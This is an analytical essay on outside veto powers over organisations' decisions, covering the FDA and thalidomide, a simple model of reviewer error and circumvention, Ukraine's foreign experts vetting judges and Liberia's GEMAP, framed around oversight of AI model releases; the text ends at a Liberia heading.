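# Outside Veto Power over an Organisation's Key Decisions: When It Works, When It Fails, and What This Means for Auditors of AI Releases

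## What a veto right is and when it can help

A veto right is the power to stop an appointment or decision that others have proposed, without the power to choose what replaces it. Most familiar vetoes operate within a single system, like a president's veto over bills. Others belong to outsiders, so a state, a union or a company cannot act without the agreement of someone it does not control. For example, foreign experts in Ukraine have been able to block judicial candidates, and in June 2026 the US government made the AI developer Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. Several proposals would give independent auditors a say over when AI companies release new models. Outside vetoes have a long record in other fields, and one of the best-known successes comes from medicine.

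### The sleeping pill that the FDA would not approve

In September 1960 the American drug company Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to sell thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe since about 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA in August. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her as saying that her supervisors gave her the application because they thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start for the newest person in the office.

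The law at the time favoured Merrell. Kelsey explains in her memoir, which the FDA hosts, that the agency had sixty days to object to a new drug, and that if it found nothing wrong or forgot the date, the company could start selling. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in the application. Merrell's clinical evidence came to about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA wrote back that the application was incomplete, Merrell sent more, and the FDA wrote back again. Early in 1961, while browsing the *British Medical Journal*, Kelsey found a letter about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for some time. Merrell's representative also knew about the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. If the drug could harm an adult's nerves in a few months, it might also harm a fetus over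 nine, and Merrell had no study that could settle the question. The company pressed for approval before Christmas, the best season for selling sedatives.

At the end of November 1961, Merrell reported that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago*, a short history from the FDA, that thousands of European children had missing or shortened limbs. Kelsey recalls a count of about seventeen in the United States.

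### What counts as a veto

The FDA was the veto holder here, the outside person or body with the veto right. Merrell was the overseen body, meaning the state, organisation or company whose decision the veto holder can block. In the AI proposals, that decision is usually a release decision, an AI developer's decision to make a model available to customers, to the public or for wide use inside the company. Some proposals rely on an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that would hold a government licence to check a developer's safety claims and practices.

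In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished the power to resolve from the power to reject. The power to resolve includes giving orders and amending other people's. The power to reject is only the power to annul, so when someone with only that power approves a measure, they are just promising not to annul it. A regulator that tells a company it would accept the product with a different label has gone beyond rejecting and begun to amend. A veto holder whom nobody can avoid probably gains a good deal of informal power by suggesting such changes.

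A power to appoint is larger still. In *The Federalist 66* (1788), a defence of the proposed US constitution, Alexander Hamilton pointed out that the Senate could reject a president's nominee and force another choice but could not choose anyone itself. Senators also could not be sure that the next nominee would be any better, so they might approve one person while preferring another.

An advisory opinion is an outside assessment that the overseen body may lawfully disregard, which makes it weaker than a veto. In *The Hole in the Whole*, Krasner (2004) describes the oil pipeline between Chad and Cameroon, where the World Bank insisted on an International Advisory Group. The group would visit at least twice a year and make recommendations on governance and the use of the money, but the two governments could ignore them. Stronger World Bank proposals had failed after members of the Bank's own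 board objected. An audit report, by contrast, is a finding about facts, such as that a company's accounts are accurate or that it ran the tests it says it ran. It can block a decision only if a rule forbids the overseen body to proceed without a clean report.

The power to punish afterwards may be enough where money can repair the damage, but money could not repair the damage thalidomide did. Kelsey also mentions that withdrawing a drug after approval was tedious, which made her keener to settle every doubt beforehand.

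### Overrides, defaults and ways round

An override is a rule that lets the overseen body or a higher authority set a veto aside. For example, Congress can override the US president's veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. In *The Federalist 73*, Publius argued that presidents would use a veto with an override more often than an absolute one, because a president who would be afraid to kill a law outright might readily send it back for reconsideration.

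The default rule settles whether a decision goes ahead or stays blocked if the veto holder does not respond in time. Merrell benefited from a default of going ahead. Kelsey recalls a reminder on the fifty-ninth day after each application arrived, and had heard that the FDA once missed the deadline. In 1962, with thalidomide in the newspapers, Congress reversed the default. Clarke notes that the FDA then had 180 days to decide, and that a new drug could not go on sale without its approval. An overloaded veto holder lets bad proposals through if the default is to go ahead, and holds up good ones if the default is to block.

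Circumvention means reaching the blocked result by a route that the veto does not cover. Companies could once hand out unapproved drugs for research without asking the FDA first. While Kelsey was refusing permission to sell thalidomide, Merrell gave it to more than 1,000 doctors, though the FDA believed that only thirty or forty had it. Merrell told some of them that approval was near and that they need not bother much with records. In about half of the known American cases of harm, the drug had come from abroad, and the FDA linked the others to Merrell's trial supplies. The veto kept thalidomide off the market, but all the harm that the FDA could trace came through these two routes, which the veto did not cover. The rules that followed required companies to send the FDA safety information before they tested a drug on people.

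### Formal and real authority

The right to say no is of limited use to someone who cannot tell what to refuse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. What separates them is information. In their model a superior and a subordinate both look into a set of possible projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and either can improve the odds by working harder. Write B for the superior's gain from her own favourite project, and α for the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

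E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The E·B term comes from the cases she understands, where she picks for herself. The rest comes from cases where only the subordinate understands the options and she approves his suggestion because, on average, it beats doing nothing. Suppose she understands 30% of the files and he understands 90%. She really decides 30% of the time, and he decides 63% of the time with her formal approval. Overload and urgency both lower E. For urgency, Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the document to arrive and then have little choice but to accept it.

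A veto holder has less power than this superior, who can impose a project of her own. But a footnote in the paper matters more for vetoes than the main result does, and arguably more than anything else in it.

 

Approving every proposal is the ignorant superior's best policy only because nothing the subordinate would propose can leave her worse off. If one possible project would seriously harm her, and the subordinate can prove which project is which, she regains some power because she can refuse any proposal until he shows that it is not the harmful one.

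Kelsey was in a similar position. She did not know that thalidomide deformed limbs, and she describes her objections as theoretical, based largely on the absence of evidence that the drug was safe. She could keep withholding approval because Merrell had to prove the drug's safety. Putting the burden of proof on the company only works if the reviewer can check the evidence. A medical officer can recognise a weak clinical report, but if only the company can interpret the evidence, a reviewer who asks for proof still has to trust the company.

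A reviewer with a veto may also learn less than an adviser without one, which is a real disadvantage of giving an adviser a veto. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's does better to keep quiet, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. He would not have this reason to keep quiet if the superior could not overrule him. Merrell's reticence about nerve damage fits this pattern, although the FDA investigated whether the company had been negligent and could not establish that it had.

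### When the overseen body is a state

A company has to obey the law of the country it sells in, but a state has no such superior, so an outsider's veto over a state's decisions normally rests on the state's own agreement. Krasner divides sovereignty into recognition by other states, which lets a government sign agreements; freedom from outside interference, often called Westphalian sovereignty; and domestic sovereignty, meaning the institutions that govern a country and how well they work. In what he calls shared sovereignty, a government signs an agreement that brings outsiders into some of its own authority structures for an indefinite period, giving up some autonomy in the hope of better government. Krasner's *Sharing Sovereignty* argues that this is worth trying because the usual tools, aid for better governance and temporary international administration, were inadequate.

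Krasner argues that such a deal lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that those able to break it expect to end up worse off if they do. The Ottoman Empire could not meet its foreign debts in 1875, and in 1881 it accepted a Council of the Public Debt with members selected by foreign creditors. The council controlled the revenue from salt, tobacco and several taxes. Greece later had to accept an international commission that could limit new Greek borrowing. Neither government liked the arrangement, but breaking it would have shut them out of the capital markets.

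Most shared sovereignty goes well beyond a veto. Ciorciari's *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* covers foreign judges who sit in mixed courts and foreign police who make arrests. A co-signature arrangement gives the outside party less power, a veto over spending, because no payment is valid without its signature. The conditions lenders attach to aid can leave a government with very little choice, but unlike a co-signature, they do not give the lender formal authority to govern.

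### A numerical model

Suppose 100 proposals come up and 20 are bad. A strong reviewer stops 80% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 10% of the good ones, so 4 bad and 72 good proposals get through. About 5% of the proposals that get through are then bad, down from 20% without the reviewer. A weak reviewer also stops 10% of the good proposals but only 30% of the bad ones, so 14 bad and 72 good proposals get through, and about 16% of them are bad.

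Let H be the harm from a bad decision that goes ahead and C the loss from blocking a good one. Averaged over all 100 proposals, the strong reviewer's veto does more good than harm if 0.16H exceeds 0.08C, so H need only be more than half of C. The weak reviewer's veto does so if 0.06H exceeds 0.08C, which requires H to be more than a third larger than C. A veto is harder to justify when bad proposals are rare. If only 2 proposals in 100 are bad, even the strong reviewer stops 1.6 bad ones and blocks 9.8 good ones, so H has to be more than six times C.

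Publius thought a veto was clearly worthwhile because the harm of losing a few good laws was small beside the benefit of stopping bad ones. But he was judging legislation, and he already thought legislatures passed too much of it. His judgement may not apply to medicines, because blocking a useful one leaves patients without treatment, which is a different sort of loss.

Circumvention changes the results, and it matters a great deal which proposals go round.

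| Case | Bad ones through | Good ones through | Bad share | Veto pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 20 | 80 | 20% | – |
| Strong reviewer | 4 | 72 | 5% | H > 0.5C |
| Weak reviewer | 14 | 72 | 16% | H > 1.33C |
| Strong reviewer, half of all proposals go round | 12 | 76 | 14% | H > 0.5C |
| Strong reviewer, half of the bad ones go round | 12 | 72 | 14% | H > C |
| Strong reviewer, all of the bad ones go round | 20 | 72 | 22% | never |

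If half of all proposals evade the veto regardless of quality, it does half as much good and half as much harm, and the test for whether it is worth having stays the same. If only bad proposals evade it, the harm stays the same while the benefit shrinks. If every bad proposal evades it, the veto blocks only good ones, and the mix that goes ahead is worse than with no veto. Evasion by bad proposals is the more likely pattern, because people who know that their proposal would fail have the most to gain from avoiding the veto.

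The model's biggest simplification is that it holds the 100 proposals fixed. Publius expected a veto to have much of its effect without being used, because people who foresee an obstacle often do not try. In September 2025 U.S. Steel reversed a plan to stop work at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to Fortune (2025), the US government had acquired a "golden share", a veto over certain company decisions, as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the firm. In a statement reported by TTNews (2025), the White House credited the threat of using that veto for the reversal. A count of formal vetoes would miss this effect. People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether closing the plant was a bad proposal.

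Proposers can also change a proposal to win approval. Merrell offered to print a warning about pregnancy on the label and brought its own clinical investigators to a meeting with the FDA to argue for the drug. A weak reviewer will struggle to tell whether a change of this kind makes a product safer or only makes it look safer.

The reviewer may also be biased. Publius warned that "a power over a man's support is a power over his will", and this applies wherever the overseen body pays the veto holder. Kelsey recalls that colleagues left for jobs at drug firms, and that she heard stories of company men taking reviewers to expensive restaurants before her time. Reviewers can also be biased towards blocking. A reviewer who approves a disastrous drug will be criticised for years, while the patients who would have benefited from a blocked drug mostly never find out, so a cautious reviewer may stop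 far more than 10% of the good proposals.

### How outside vetoes fail

A capacity gap is a shortage of the staff, skill, time, money or information that the veto holder needs to judge well. In the model, it turns the strong reviewer into the weak one. In 1960 the FDA had about twelve or thirteen medical officers for new drugs, some of them half-time, and the thalidomide file filled four volumes, each the size of a telephone directory. Kelsey happened to have time for it because she was new and did not yet have much other work.

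Sovereignty cost is what the overseen body loses in self-government, legitimacy or control when an outsider can block it. Unlike C, it arises even when the reviewer makes no mistake. If K is the sovereignty cost per proposal, the strong reviewer's veto is worthwhile only if 0.16H exceeds 0.08C + K. The overseen body bears K on every proposal, including the 72 good ones that pass, so a veto that covers many routine decisions can do more harm than good even when the reviewer is excellent.

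Local opposition is resistance to the veto from people inside the overseen body or its political system. They may work around the veto, withhold information, or campaign to end the arrangement. Ciorciari finds that most sovereignty-sharing deals began when a government badly needed foreign support, and that its leaders kept the right to withdraw consent. That right often becomes easier to use as the state recovers and its foreign partners turn their attention elsewhere. In 2007, Guatemala agreed to let a UN-appointed commission investigate corruption. The commission's inquiries eventually reached the president's office, and it closed in 2019.

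## Ukraine: foreign experts who can block the appointment of judges

From 2018, a council of six foreign experts could keep any candidate off Ukraine's High Anti-Corruption Court, which tries the country's most serious corruption cases. The council had a narrower job than the Guatemalan commission, because it did not investigate anyone.

### Why Ukraine wanted outsiders

After the 2014 revolution, Ukraine's new government tried to remove officials and judges who had served the old regime. U4's *Integrity Councils in Ukraine*, a study from an anti-corruption research centre, describes how little this achieved. About 90% of those who lost their jobs under a lustration law won them back in court because the procedure was badly flawed. A separate commission that screened judges received complaints about 305 of the country's roughly 8,000 judges, but only 25 had lost their posts by the end of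 2019.

Ukraine then set up an outside advisory body, the Public Integrity Council, in 2016. Its members are twenty unpaid lawyers, academics, journalists and campaigners, selected by Ukrainian NGOs. The council gives opinions on the honesty of judges and candidates to the High Qualification Commission of Judges (HQCJ), the state body that examines them. The commission could override negative opinions, and reportedly did so in two thirds of cases. Of the 120 people it selected for a re-established Supreme Court, 30 had a negative opinion from the council.

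By then Ukraine also had a new bureau to investigate senior officials and a special prosecutor's office to charge them, but their work would achieve little if judges took bribes. Reformers wanted a separate court for these cases. According to U4, one of the main reasons was that experts nominated by international organisations and donors could vet its judges from the start. This time the experts' votes would count in deciding which judges were appointed.

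### How a joint session works

The Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Competition Commissions with the Participation of International (Foreign) Experts* (2026), a Ukrainian review of all these selection bodies, sets out the rules. The Public Council of International Experts (PCIE) has six members, whom the commission appoints only from nominees of international organisations. Each must have worked outside Ukraine for at least five years prosecuting or judging corruption cases or supervising their investigation. The experts examine whether candidates and their families could have afforded what they own, whether candidates' lifestyles fit their positions, and whether they have the knowledge and skills for the work.

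Any three of the six experts can call a candidate to a joint session with the commission. The candidate then needs votes from a majority of the two bodies combined, including at least half of the experts. The commission has 16 members, so in a full joint session of 22, a candidate needs 12 votes, including at least 3 from experts.

| Commission votes in favour (of 16) | Expert votes in favour (of 6) | Total | Result |
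|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 18 | Blocked, too few experts |
| 9 | 3 | 12 | Passes |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | Blocked, no majority |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | Passes |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | Blocked, no majority |

Four experts can therefore stop a candidate whom the whole commission supports. The experts cannot put anyone on the court themselves, because even if all six support a candidate, six commission members must also agree, and other bodies then make the appointment.

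Calling a session makes things harder for a candidate even if the experts turn out to be satisfied. The law requires a majority of the joint membership, so abstaining or staying away seems to count the same as voting against. If the session does not decide in the candidate's favour, the candidate is excluded by default.

The burden of proof also lies with the candidate, as it lay with Merrell in the thalidomide case. Those at the session decide whether there is reasonable doubt about the candidate's integrity, and nobody has to prove that the candidate took a bribe. This matters a good deal for the foreign experts, who know less than Ukrainian lawyers about the people in the Ukrainian courts. A prosecutor from Vilnius or London can still see that a flat cost more than its owner had earned, and ask for the missing documents.

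### Three competitions

| | 2018–19 | 2023–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 39 | 25 | 23 |
| Candidates left before the joint sessions | 113 | 7 | 73 |
| Called to a joint session | 49 | 7 | 73 |
| Continued after it | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Judges appointed | 38 | 2 | 16 |

The first experts took office on 6 November 2018 and finished on 28 January 2019. They called 49 of the 113 remaining candidates to a joint session, or 43% (the Agency for Legislative Initiatives incorrectly gives 47%). Three of the 49 withdrew, 39 failed and 7 continued. The president appointed 38 judges that April. At most seven of them had passed a joint session, so at least 31 joined the court without one, because fewer than three experts wanted to question them.

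The second competition filled only 2 of 25 posts, mainly because few applicants passed the tests that came before the experts' review. TI Ukraine (2025), the national branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, reports that 161 of the 238 applicants met the formal requirements and 140 turned up for the first test. A cognitive test with a very high pass mark eliminated 64% of those who took it. The bank of legal questions contained errors, so people had to memorise wrong answers. Only 44 reached the practical assignment and only 7 passed it, none of them for the court's Appeals Chamber. The experts called all seven and five failed, but 18 posts would have stayed empty even if all seven had passed.

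In the third competition, more people passed the exams. Of 205 applicants, 73 were left when the experts met in February 2026. Ukrainian Judiciary's *PCIE initiates a special joint meeting with the HQCJ* (2026) records that the experts called all 73 to a special joint meeting. Every remaining candidate therefore needed the experts' agreement, whereas in 2018 the experts had picked out only the candidates they doubted.

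The High Qualification Commission of Judges of Ukraine reported in *Competition for the High Anti-Corruption Court* (2026) that 69 candidates took part in the sessions, 7 withdrew and 22 passed. The first two figures add up to 76, but there were only 73 candidates. Most likely, three people took part and then withdrew. If so, the votes eliminated 44 people, and they could not have eliminated more than 47.

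In this case the veto limited how many posts Ukraine could fill. There were about three candidates for each post before the sessions, but fewer candidates than posts afterwards. The commission defended this, saying that the quality of judges took absolute precedence over their number.

About two thirds of those who took part failed. The strong reviewer in the numerical model would reject two thirds of candidates only if about four in five were bad. So either most of the lawyers who pass these exams are unfit for the court, or the sessions also reject a fair number of honest people. Both are probably true to some extent, since a candidate can fail on doubt alone.

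The commission then interviewed the 22, and after that the High Council of Justice, the judiciary's main governing body, could still refuse to recommend them. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that presidential decrees of 21 August put eleven judges on the court and five in its Appeals Chamber. One of the sixteen was already a judge of the court, so the court gained fifteen people. According to TI Ukraine (2026), one of the other six had a recommendation but no decree yet, two were waiting for the High Council of Justice to resume their interviews, and three were waiting for vacancies.

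### What the court's record can show

To judge whether this process works, we would need to know whether the judges who went through it are more honest, or decide cases more fairly, than judges elsewhere in Ukraine. TI Ukraine instead reports the court's workload. The number of pending criminal cases grew from 149 in 2019 to 287 in 2024, although judges got through cases 2.2 times as fast as before. Over the same years, the court took on civil cases about unexplained wealth and the seizure of assets from people under sanctions. These figures show that the court has too few judges for its work, but they don't measure bribery.

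Blocking a good candidate leaves a judge's seat empty, which slows someone's trial. The exams caused far more of this delay than the experts did, at least up to 2025.

There is a little evidence about the judges' integrity. At least three of those appointed in 2019 applied for promotion in 2025, and a new set of experts had to vet them along with the other applicants. All three passed, and TI Ukraine lists them first, second and seventh in the final ranking. The second panel's agreement with the first is reassuring, but we can't tell how reassuring without knowing how many sitting judges applied and failed. In August 2026, the High Council of Justice had still not finished processing two of the three applications.

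Even if the court's judges had a spotless record, it would be hard to credit the veto for it. Candidates for this court also face tougher entry requirements than other judges, and anyone can watch their interviews live. Most of the 2019 judges never had a joint session, so the veto's own effect was to keep out 39 candidates, and no one can know how they would have judged.

The experts' veto may also have deterred some people from applying. Some candidates withdraw because they anticipate the questions. Three candidates withdrew in the first competition and seven in the third, though people also withdraw for more ordinary reasons.

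### The council that could only advise

The Public Integrity Council does much the same work as the foreign experts but has no vote. U4 says in one place that the commission needs eleven of its sixteen votes to override the Council, and in another that it needs a simple majority. The commission often overrode it, including in cases of false declarations, unexplained income and gross human rights violations, and judges to whom the Council had given negative opinions kept their posts. By contrast, in the first competition for the anti-corruption court, 39 of the 46 candidates who went through a joint session of the commission and the foreign experts were eliminated.

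The two figures are not quite comparable, because the foreign experts chose whom to call and the commission voted alongside them. The account of the overrides also relies on civil society experts, who had campaigned for the council. An override is not always a mistake. According to the Agency for Legislative Initiatives, the Integrity Council issued 298 negative opinions in 2025 and made 30 decisions to cancel earlier ones. In the cancellations the Agency studied, the council had changed its mind after the judge explained further. If those opinions had been binding immediately, judges would have lost their careers because of misunderstandings.

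The council also had a far larger job. In 2019 its twenty volunteers went through 1,682 judges' files and produced 472 negative opinions. The six foreign experts, who receive a Supreme Court judge's salary during a competition, had 49 candidates in their busiest month of that year's selection and 73 in 2026. Some of the difference in results may come from capacity rather than power, because a thorough file is harder to override.

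Ukraine kept the council weak because many lawyers thought the constitution did not allow the state to hand such decisions to a body outside the judiciary. U4 adds that the commission has had new members since 2023 and may now defer to the council more than the previous members did.

### Candidates whom the experts cleared and parliament did not appoint

Ukraine's Constitutional Court has a different arrangement, with a six-member Advisory Group of Experts. The president, parliament and the Congress of Judges, who all appoint some of the court's judges, each name one member, and international partners nominate the other three. A candidate needs four votes, including at least two from the internationally nominated members. In one case, three Ukrainian members and one foreign member voted for a candidate, who did not advance because there was no second foreign vote.

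If the group splits three to three twice, the side with at least two of the international nominees wins. This gives the international nominees more than a veto, because the three of them can clear someone whom all three Ukrainian members oppose. The power to appoint still belongs to the president, parliament or the Congress.

The Agency for Legislative Initiatives counted 133 candidacies in eight competitions by late 2025, with more than twenty people applying more than once. Of these, 41 were withdrawn and one got no decision. The group assessed the remaining 91 for "high moral qualities" and passed 37. Seventeen of the 37 also passed the test of legal competence, and the other 20 failed it, two of them in January 2026. Only four of the 17 became judges.

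The 17 cleared candidates could never all have become judges, because the group must clear at least two for every vacancy. But parliament also left seats empty when it had enough candidates. It received a list of six for two seats in February 2025, and that October none of the four remaining candidates got enough votes, so parliament started a new competition. The president had still not appointed one recommended candidate more than a year after the recommendation.

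The requirement of two candidates per seat also makes a strict veto more likely to leave seats empty. Competitions for the seats that belong to the Congress of Judges failed in December 2024, May 2025 and January 2026 because too few people passed. As of April 2026, five seats on the court were empty, some because of the experts and others because of the politicians.

### Who nominates the experts

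Outside nominees have sat on several other Ukrainian selection bodies, and the rules differ in ways that matter.

| Body | Whom it vets | Outside nominees | If the votes fall short | Their mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Council of International Experts | Judges of the High Anti-Corruption Court | 6 of 6 | Candidate is out | To May 2026 |
| Advisory Group of Experts | Judges of the Constitutional Court | 3 of 6 | Candidate is out | Three-year terms from October 2023, renewable once |
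| Ethics Council | Members of the High Council of Justice | 3 of 6 | Candidate is not cleared | Six-year terms from November 2021 |
| Commission that selects the HQCJ | Members of the HQCJ | 3 of 6 | Candidate is not cleared | Ended June 2025 |
| Disciplinary inspectors' commission | The High Council of Justice's inspectors | 3 of 6 | Candidate is not cleared | To October 2030 |
| Expert Council | Judges of two new administrative courts | 3 of 6 | No negative opinion | Three-year terms from September 2025 |
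| Public Integrity Council | Judges in general | None of 20 | No negative opinion | Continues |

The Expert Council needs four votes, two of them from outside nominees, to find a candidate unfit, whereas most of the other bodies need the same votes to find a candidate fit. Six members with the same doubts could therefore let a candidate through under the first rule and reject that candidate under the second.

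Similar commissions choose the heads of the anti-corruption agencies. In 2015 state bodies appointed most of their members, and governments could influence the result. After 2019, international organisations nominated three of the six members, and a candidate needed votes from at least two of those three, or from all three to head the agency for preventing corruption.

U4 concludes from this history that who nominated an expert matters more than whether the expert is foreign. In 2017 there was an attempt to make a little-known foreign security consultant the auditor of the anti-corruption bureau, and being foreign did not guarantee the consultant's independence. International organisations may also nominate Ukrainians to several of these commissions, and Ukrainian nominees bring a knowledge of the language and the law that outsiders lack.

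This seems right to me as far as incentives go, but the evidence for it is thin.

U4 worked from documents and did not interview anyone who sat on these bodies. The nominators and the voting rules also changed together, so the record does not show the separate effect of each change. Still, the outside nominees do not seem to have voted as a bloc taking orders. When the Advisory Group split three to three over one candidate for the Constitutional Court, two foreign members and one Ukrainian voted in favour, and the other three members voted against.

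### Opposition inside Ukraine

Many Ukrainians object that foreigners should have no say in who judges them. A bill that reached parliament in August 2025, with "restoration of state sovereignty" in its title, would end the role of foreign experts in selecting judges and law enforcement officials. The claimant in a lawsuit over the disciplinary inspectors similarly complained that the High Council of Justice had handed its constitutional duties to people who were mostly not Ukrainian citizens. The Supreme Court rejected the claim.

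The official reply is that the experts only assist, since the commission takes the decision, the High Council of Justice makes the recommendation and the president signs the decree. This is legally accurate, but it will not persuade a candidate whom four foreigners have just blocked. A better reply is that Ukraine's own parliament gave the experts this power for a limited time and can decline to renew it. The experts and the commission also agree more than the objection suggests, as the vote was unanimous in three of the five rejections of 2025.

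Another 58 members of parliament petitioned the Constitutional Court against the laws that bring in foreign experts. U4 treats the petition as resistance to reform, which it may well be, but that does not settle whether the laws are constitutional. U4 itself says the Integrity Council got only an advisory role because of constitutional doubts. The petition also puts the court in an awkward position, because its own future members must pass vetting by foreign experts.

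Some opponents sat on the selection bodies themselves. In the competition for chief anti-corruption prosecutor, which ran from August 2020 to July 2022, commission members appointed by parliament refused to vote for the candidate with the highest score. The chair then refused to open a meeting, falsely claiming that there was no quorum, and demanded an extra background check that the Prosecutor General's Office later found unnecessary. An outside veto doesn't help against this, because it can only block appointments and the obstructors wanted no appointment at all. Parliament has since changed the law on the prosecutor's office to deal with these problems.

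Funding has been another weakness. Donors pay for much of the experts' work and hire the staff who support them. When the United States suspended its aid projects, the Ukrainian government had to find other funds for several selection bodies at short notice, and the US could no longer nominate experts. Eight of the 27 international experts who served between 2022 and 2025 were American. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives suggests paying for most of these bodies out of a special fund of Ukraine's court administration. This would protect them from changes of government in the United States. But the judiciary would then pay the people who vet it, which could give it influence over them, as Publius warned.

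### Inconsistent criteria, thin reasons and weak appeals

The Agency wants to repair the system, and its June 2026 review is the most careful criticism of it. The review examined 143 interviews and compared the decisions that followed.

A candidate judged honest in one competition could be doubted in the next. When one judge applied to join the High Qualification Commission, a selection body with foreign members asked about the price of a flat in Odesa and was satisfied with the answer. In 2025 the judge applied to the anti-corruption court, was asked the same question about the flat, and failed. The Advisory Group twice cleared a candidate whom the Ethics Council had rejected, and it reversed three of its own negative findings. Reversals can be a good sign if a candidate has produced new documents, but no rule defines how serious a breach must be to count.

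Interviews also varied. Some candidates for the Constitutional Court were asked nothing about property, while others had to explain where money had come from thirty years earlier, when the Ukrainian state was new and few people kept receipts. One interviewer asked whether a candidate still found time to play an instrument. Another asked, "Are numbers not your strong point?" Ukrainian members made both remarks, so removing the foreign members would not have prevented them. Language did cause problems between the Ukrainian and foreign members, because some Ukrainian members spoke little English and interpreters could miss the finer points of old Ukrainian law.

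Some of these bodies have been criticised more than others for how they explain their decisions in writing. The commission that selected the HQCJ published a list of winners but gave the losers no written decision. The disciplinary inspectors' commission used stock phrases to explain why it chose its winners. The Ethics Council explained its rejections well but its approvals badly. The Agency found that all seven decisions on the anti-corruption court in 2025 were well structured and properly reasoned, which counts in favour of the body with the strongest veto.

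Appeals are the hardest problem. The Supreme Court has held that candidates cannot sue the Ethics Council or the commissions that select the HQCJ and the inspectors, because these bodies only assist whoever makes the final decision. This reasoning also answers the sovereignty objection, but it leaves rejected candidates without a remedy, because there is no later decision for them to challenge. Several Supreme Court judges dissented for this reason.

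Candidates for the Constitutional Court can appeal, but only on the grounds that the group lacked authority or that its decision was unsigned or gave no reasons. Candidates for the anti-corruption court can sue the HQCJ, but courts will not second-guess its view of their integrity. One of the five candidates who failed in 2025 sued and lost that November. The court reasoned that the competition had ended, as it usually has by the time a lawsuit is decided, so the decision no longer affected any of the claimant's rights.

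The Agency proposes a right of appeal for procedural violations, and says that a rejection should not always count against a candidate in later competitions. U4 would rather limit appeals, because opponents have used the courts to obstruct. Allowing appeals only on a short list of procedural grounds, with a deadline, would satisfy most of what both want.

### Aid conditions as enforcement

Krasner's test for shared sovereignty is whether a government would lose more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. By breaking the deal, Ukraine would lose money from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union, and progress towards EU membership. The IMF and the EU both tied financial aid to the creation of the anti-corruption court. An IMF programme of 2015 had already changed how the chief anti-corruption prosecutor is chosen. The selection commission used to send several names to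 the prosecutor general, who could then pick the weakest or most obedient candidate. Since 2016 it may send only one name.

Lenders mattered again when the experts' six-year mandate ran out in the autumn of 2024. Parliament extended it with 259 votes. Opanasenko's *The Parliament continued the work of the Public Council of International Experts* notes that the IMF had required the extension, and Babel's *Zelensky signed a law that will continue the work of PCIE* adds that it also helped Ukraine qualify for money from the Ukraine Facility, the EU's main aid programme. U4 describes the government as sandwiched between pressure from Ukrainian campaigners and pressure from foreign partners. Without the campaigners, the government could have dismissed the foreign partners more easily, and those partners would have known less about what to ask for.

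The leverage works best on things a lender can check, such as whether parliament has passed a law. It has worked less well on results. Under the Ukraine Facility, the anti-corruption court was supposed to have 60% more judges by early 2025. Ukraine raised the number of posts from 39 to 63 in September 2023 but had filled none of the new ones by the deadline. After the appointments of August 2026, the court had about 54 judges, if nobody else had left. Aid conditions also failed to get parliament to vote for Constitutional Court candidates it disliked.

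The EU's demands for more judges quickly and for strict vetting were also in some tension. In the third competition, strict vetting left fewer candidates than posts. Pressure to meet a staffing target might tempt a commission to lower its standards, but the commission did not visibly do so in 2026.

### The mandates run out

Parliament always meant the foreign experts to be temporary. U4 thinks they should stay until Ukraine has procedures that can resist political interference without them, but the laws mostly set end dates instead.

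The 2024 extension was nearly too short. Centre UA's *Draft bill #11426 of July 22, 2024* summarises the version that passed its first reading, which would have ended the experts' work by 1 November 2025. They would then have held no joint sessions in the third competition. The final law gave them until May 2026, and they finished their last joint sessions in March of that year.

In mid-2026 TI Ukraine warned that future competitions for the court would have no foreign experts unless parliament extended their mandate again. If it does not, the Public Integrity Council takes over their work, but the commission can override the council's opinions.

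The commission's membership will also change soon. Foreign nominees had a decisive vote in choosing the present members, who took office in June 2023, and this may be part of why the commission and the experts have agreed so often. New members are due in June 2027, but the body that selects them no longer has any foreign nominees. Judges propose half of that body's members, and prosecutors, the bar and the national academy of legal sciences propose one each. Ukrainian civil society groups object that nobody has reformed these institutions either. The European Commission asked in November 2025 for international experts to stay involved, and a bill to bring them back for three years was already before parliament. Parliament had not passed it by April 2026.

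## Liberia: foreign experts whose signature was needed to spend public money

From 2006 to 2009, a few foreign advisers in Liberia had to co-sign before the offices they worked in could commit or release public money. They worked under the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP), an agreement between Liberia and its donors that ran from 2005 to 2010. The adviser at the budget office alone dealt with perhaps a thousand spending requests a month, whereas Ukraine's foreign experts judged 73 candidates in their busiest year.

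### An agreement signed under pressure

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003 and left a transitional government in charge. Audits exposed mismanagement of public money, and donors threatened to withdraw. The transitional government called the donors' plan an attack on Liberian sovereignty, but signed the agreement, known as GEMAP, on 9 September 2005. *USAID Activities Under GEMAP in Liberia* (Dod and Nelson, 2008), an assessment for the American aid agency, lists the EU, the IMF and the World Bank among the outside partners.

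An earlier version of the plan included foreign judges, but the negotiators dropped them on constitutional grounds. GEMAP's experts could therefore refuse a corrupt payment, but trying whoever had requested it was left to Liberian courts. Cohen, Mohan and colleagues (2010) report in *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* that there had been no prosecutions for corruption by mid-2010.

Ellen Johnson Sirleaf became president in January 2006 and inherited a deal she had not signed. She supported it in public and had a financial reason to keep it, because creditors would cancel nearly all of Liberia's $4.1 billion debt only if the government carried out reforms. The deal came close to what Krasner calls a self-enforcing agreement.

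### Following a payment

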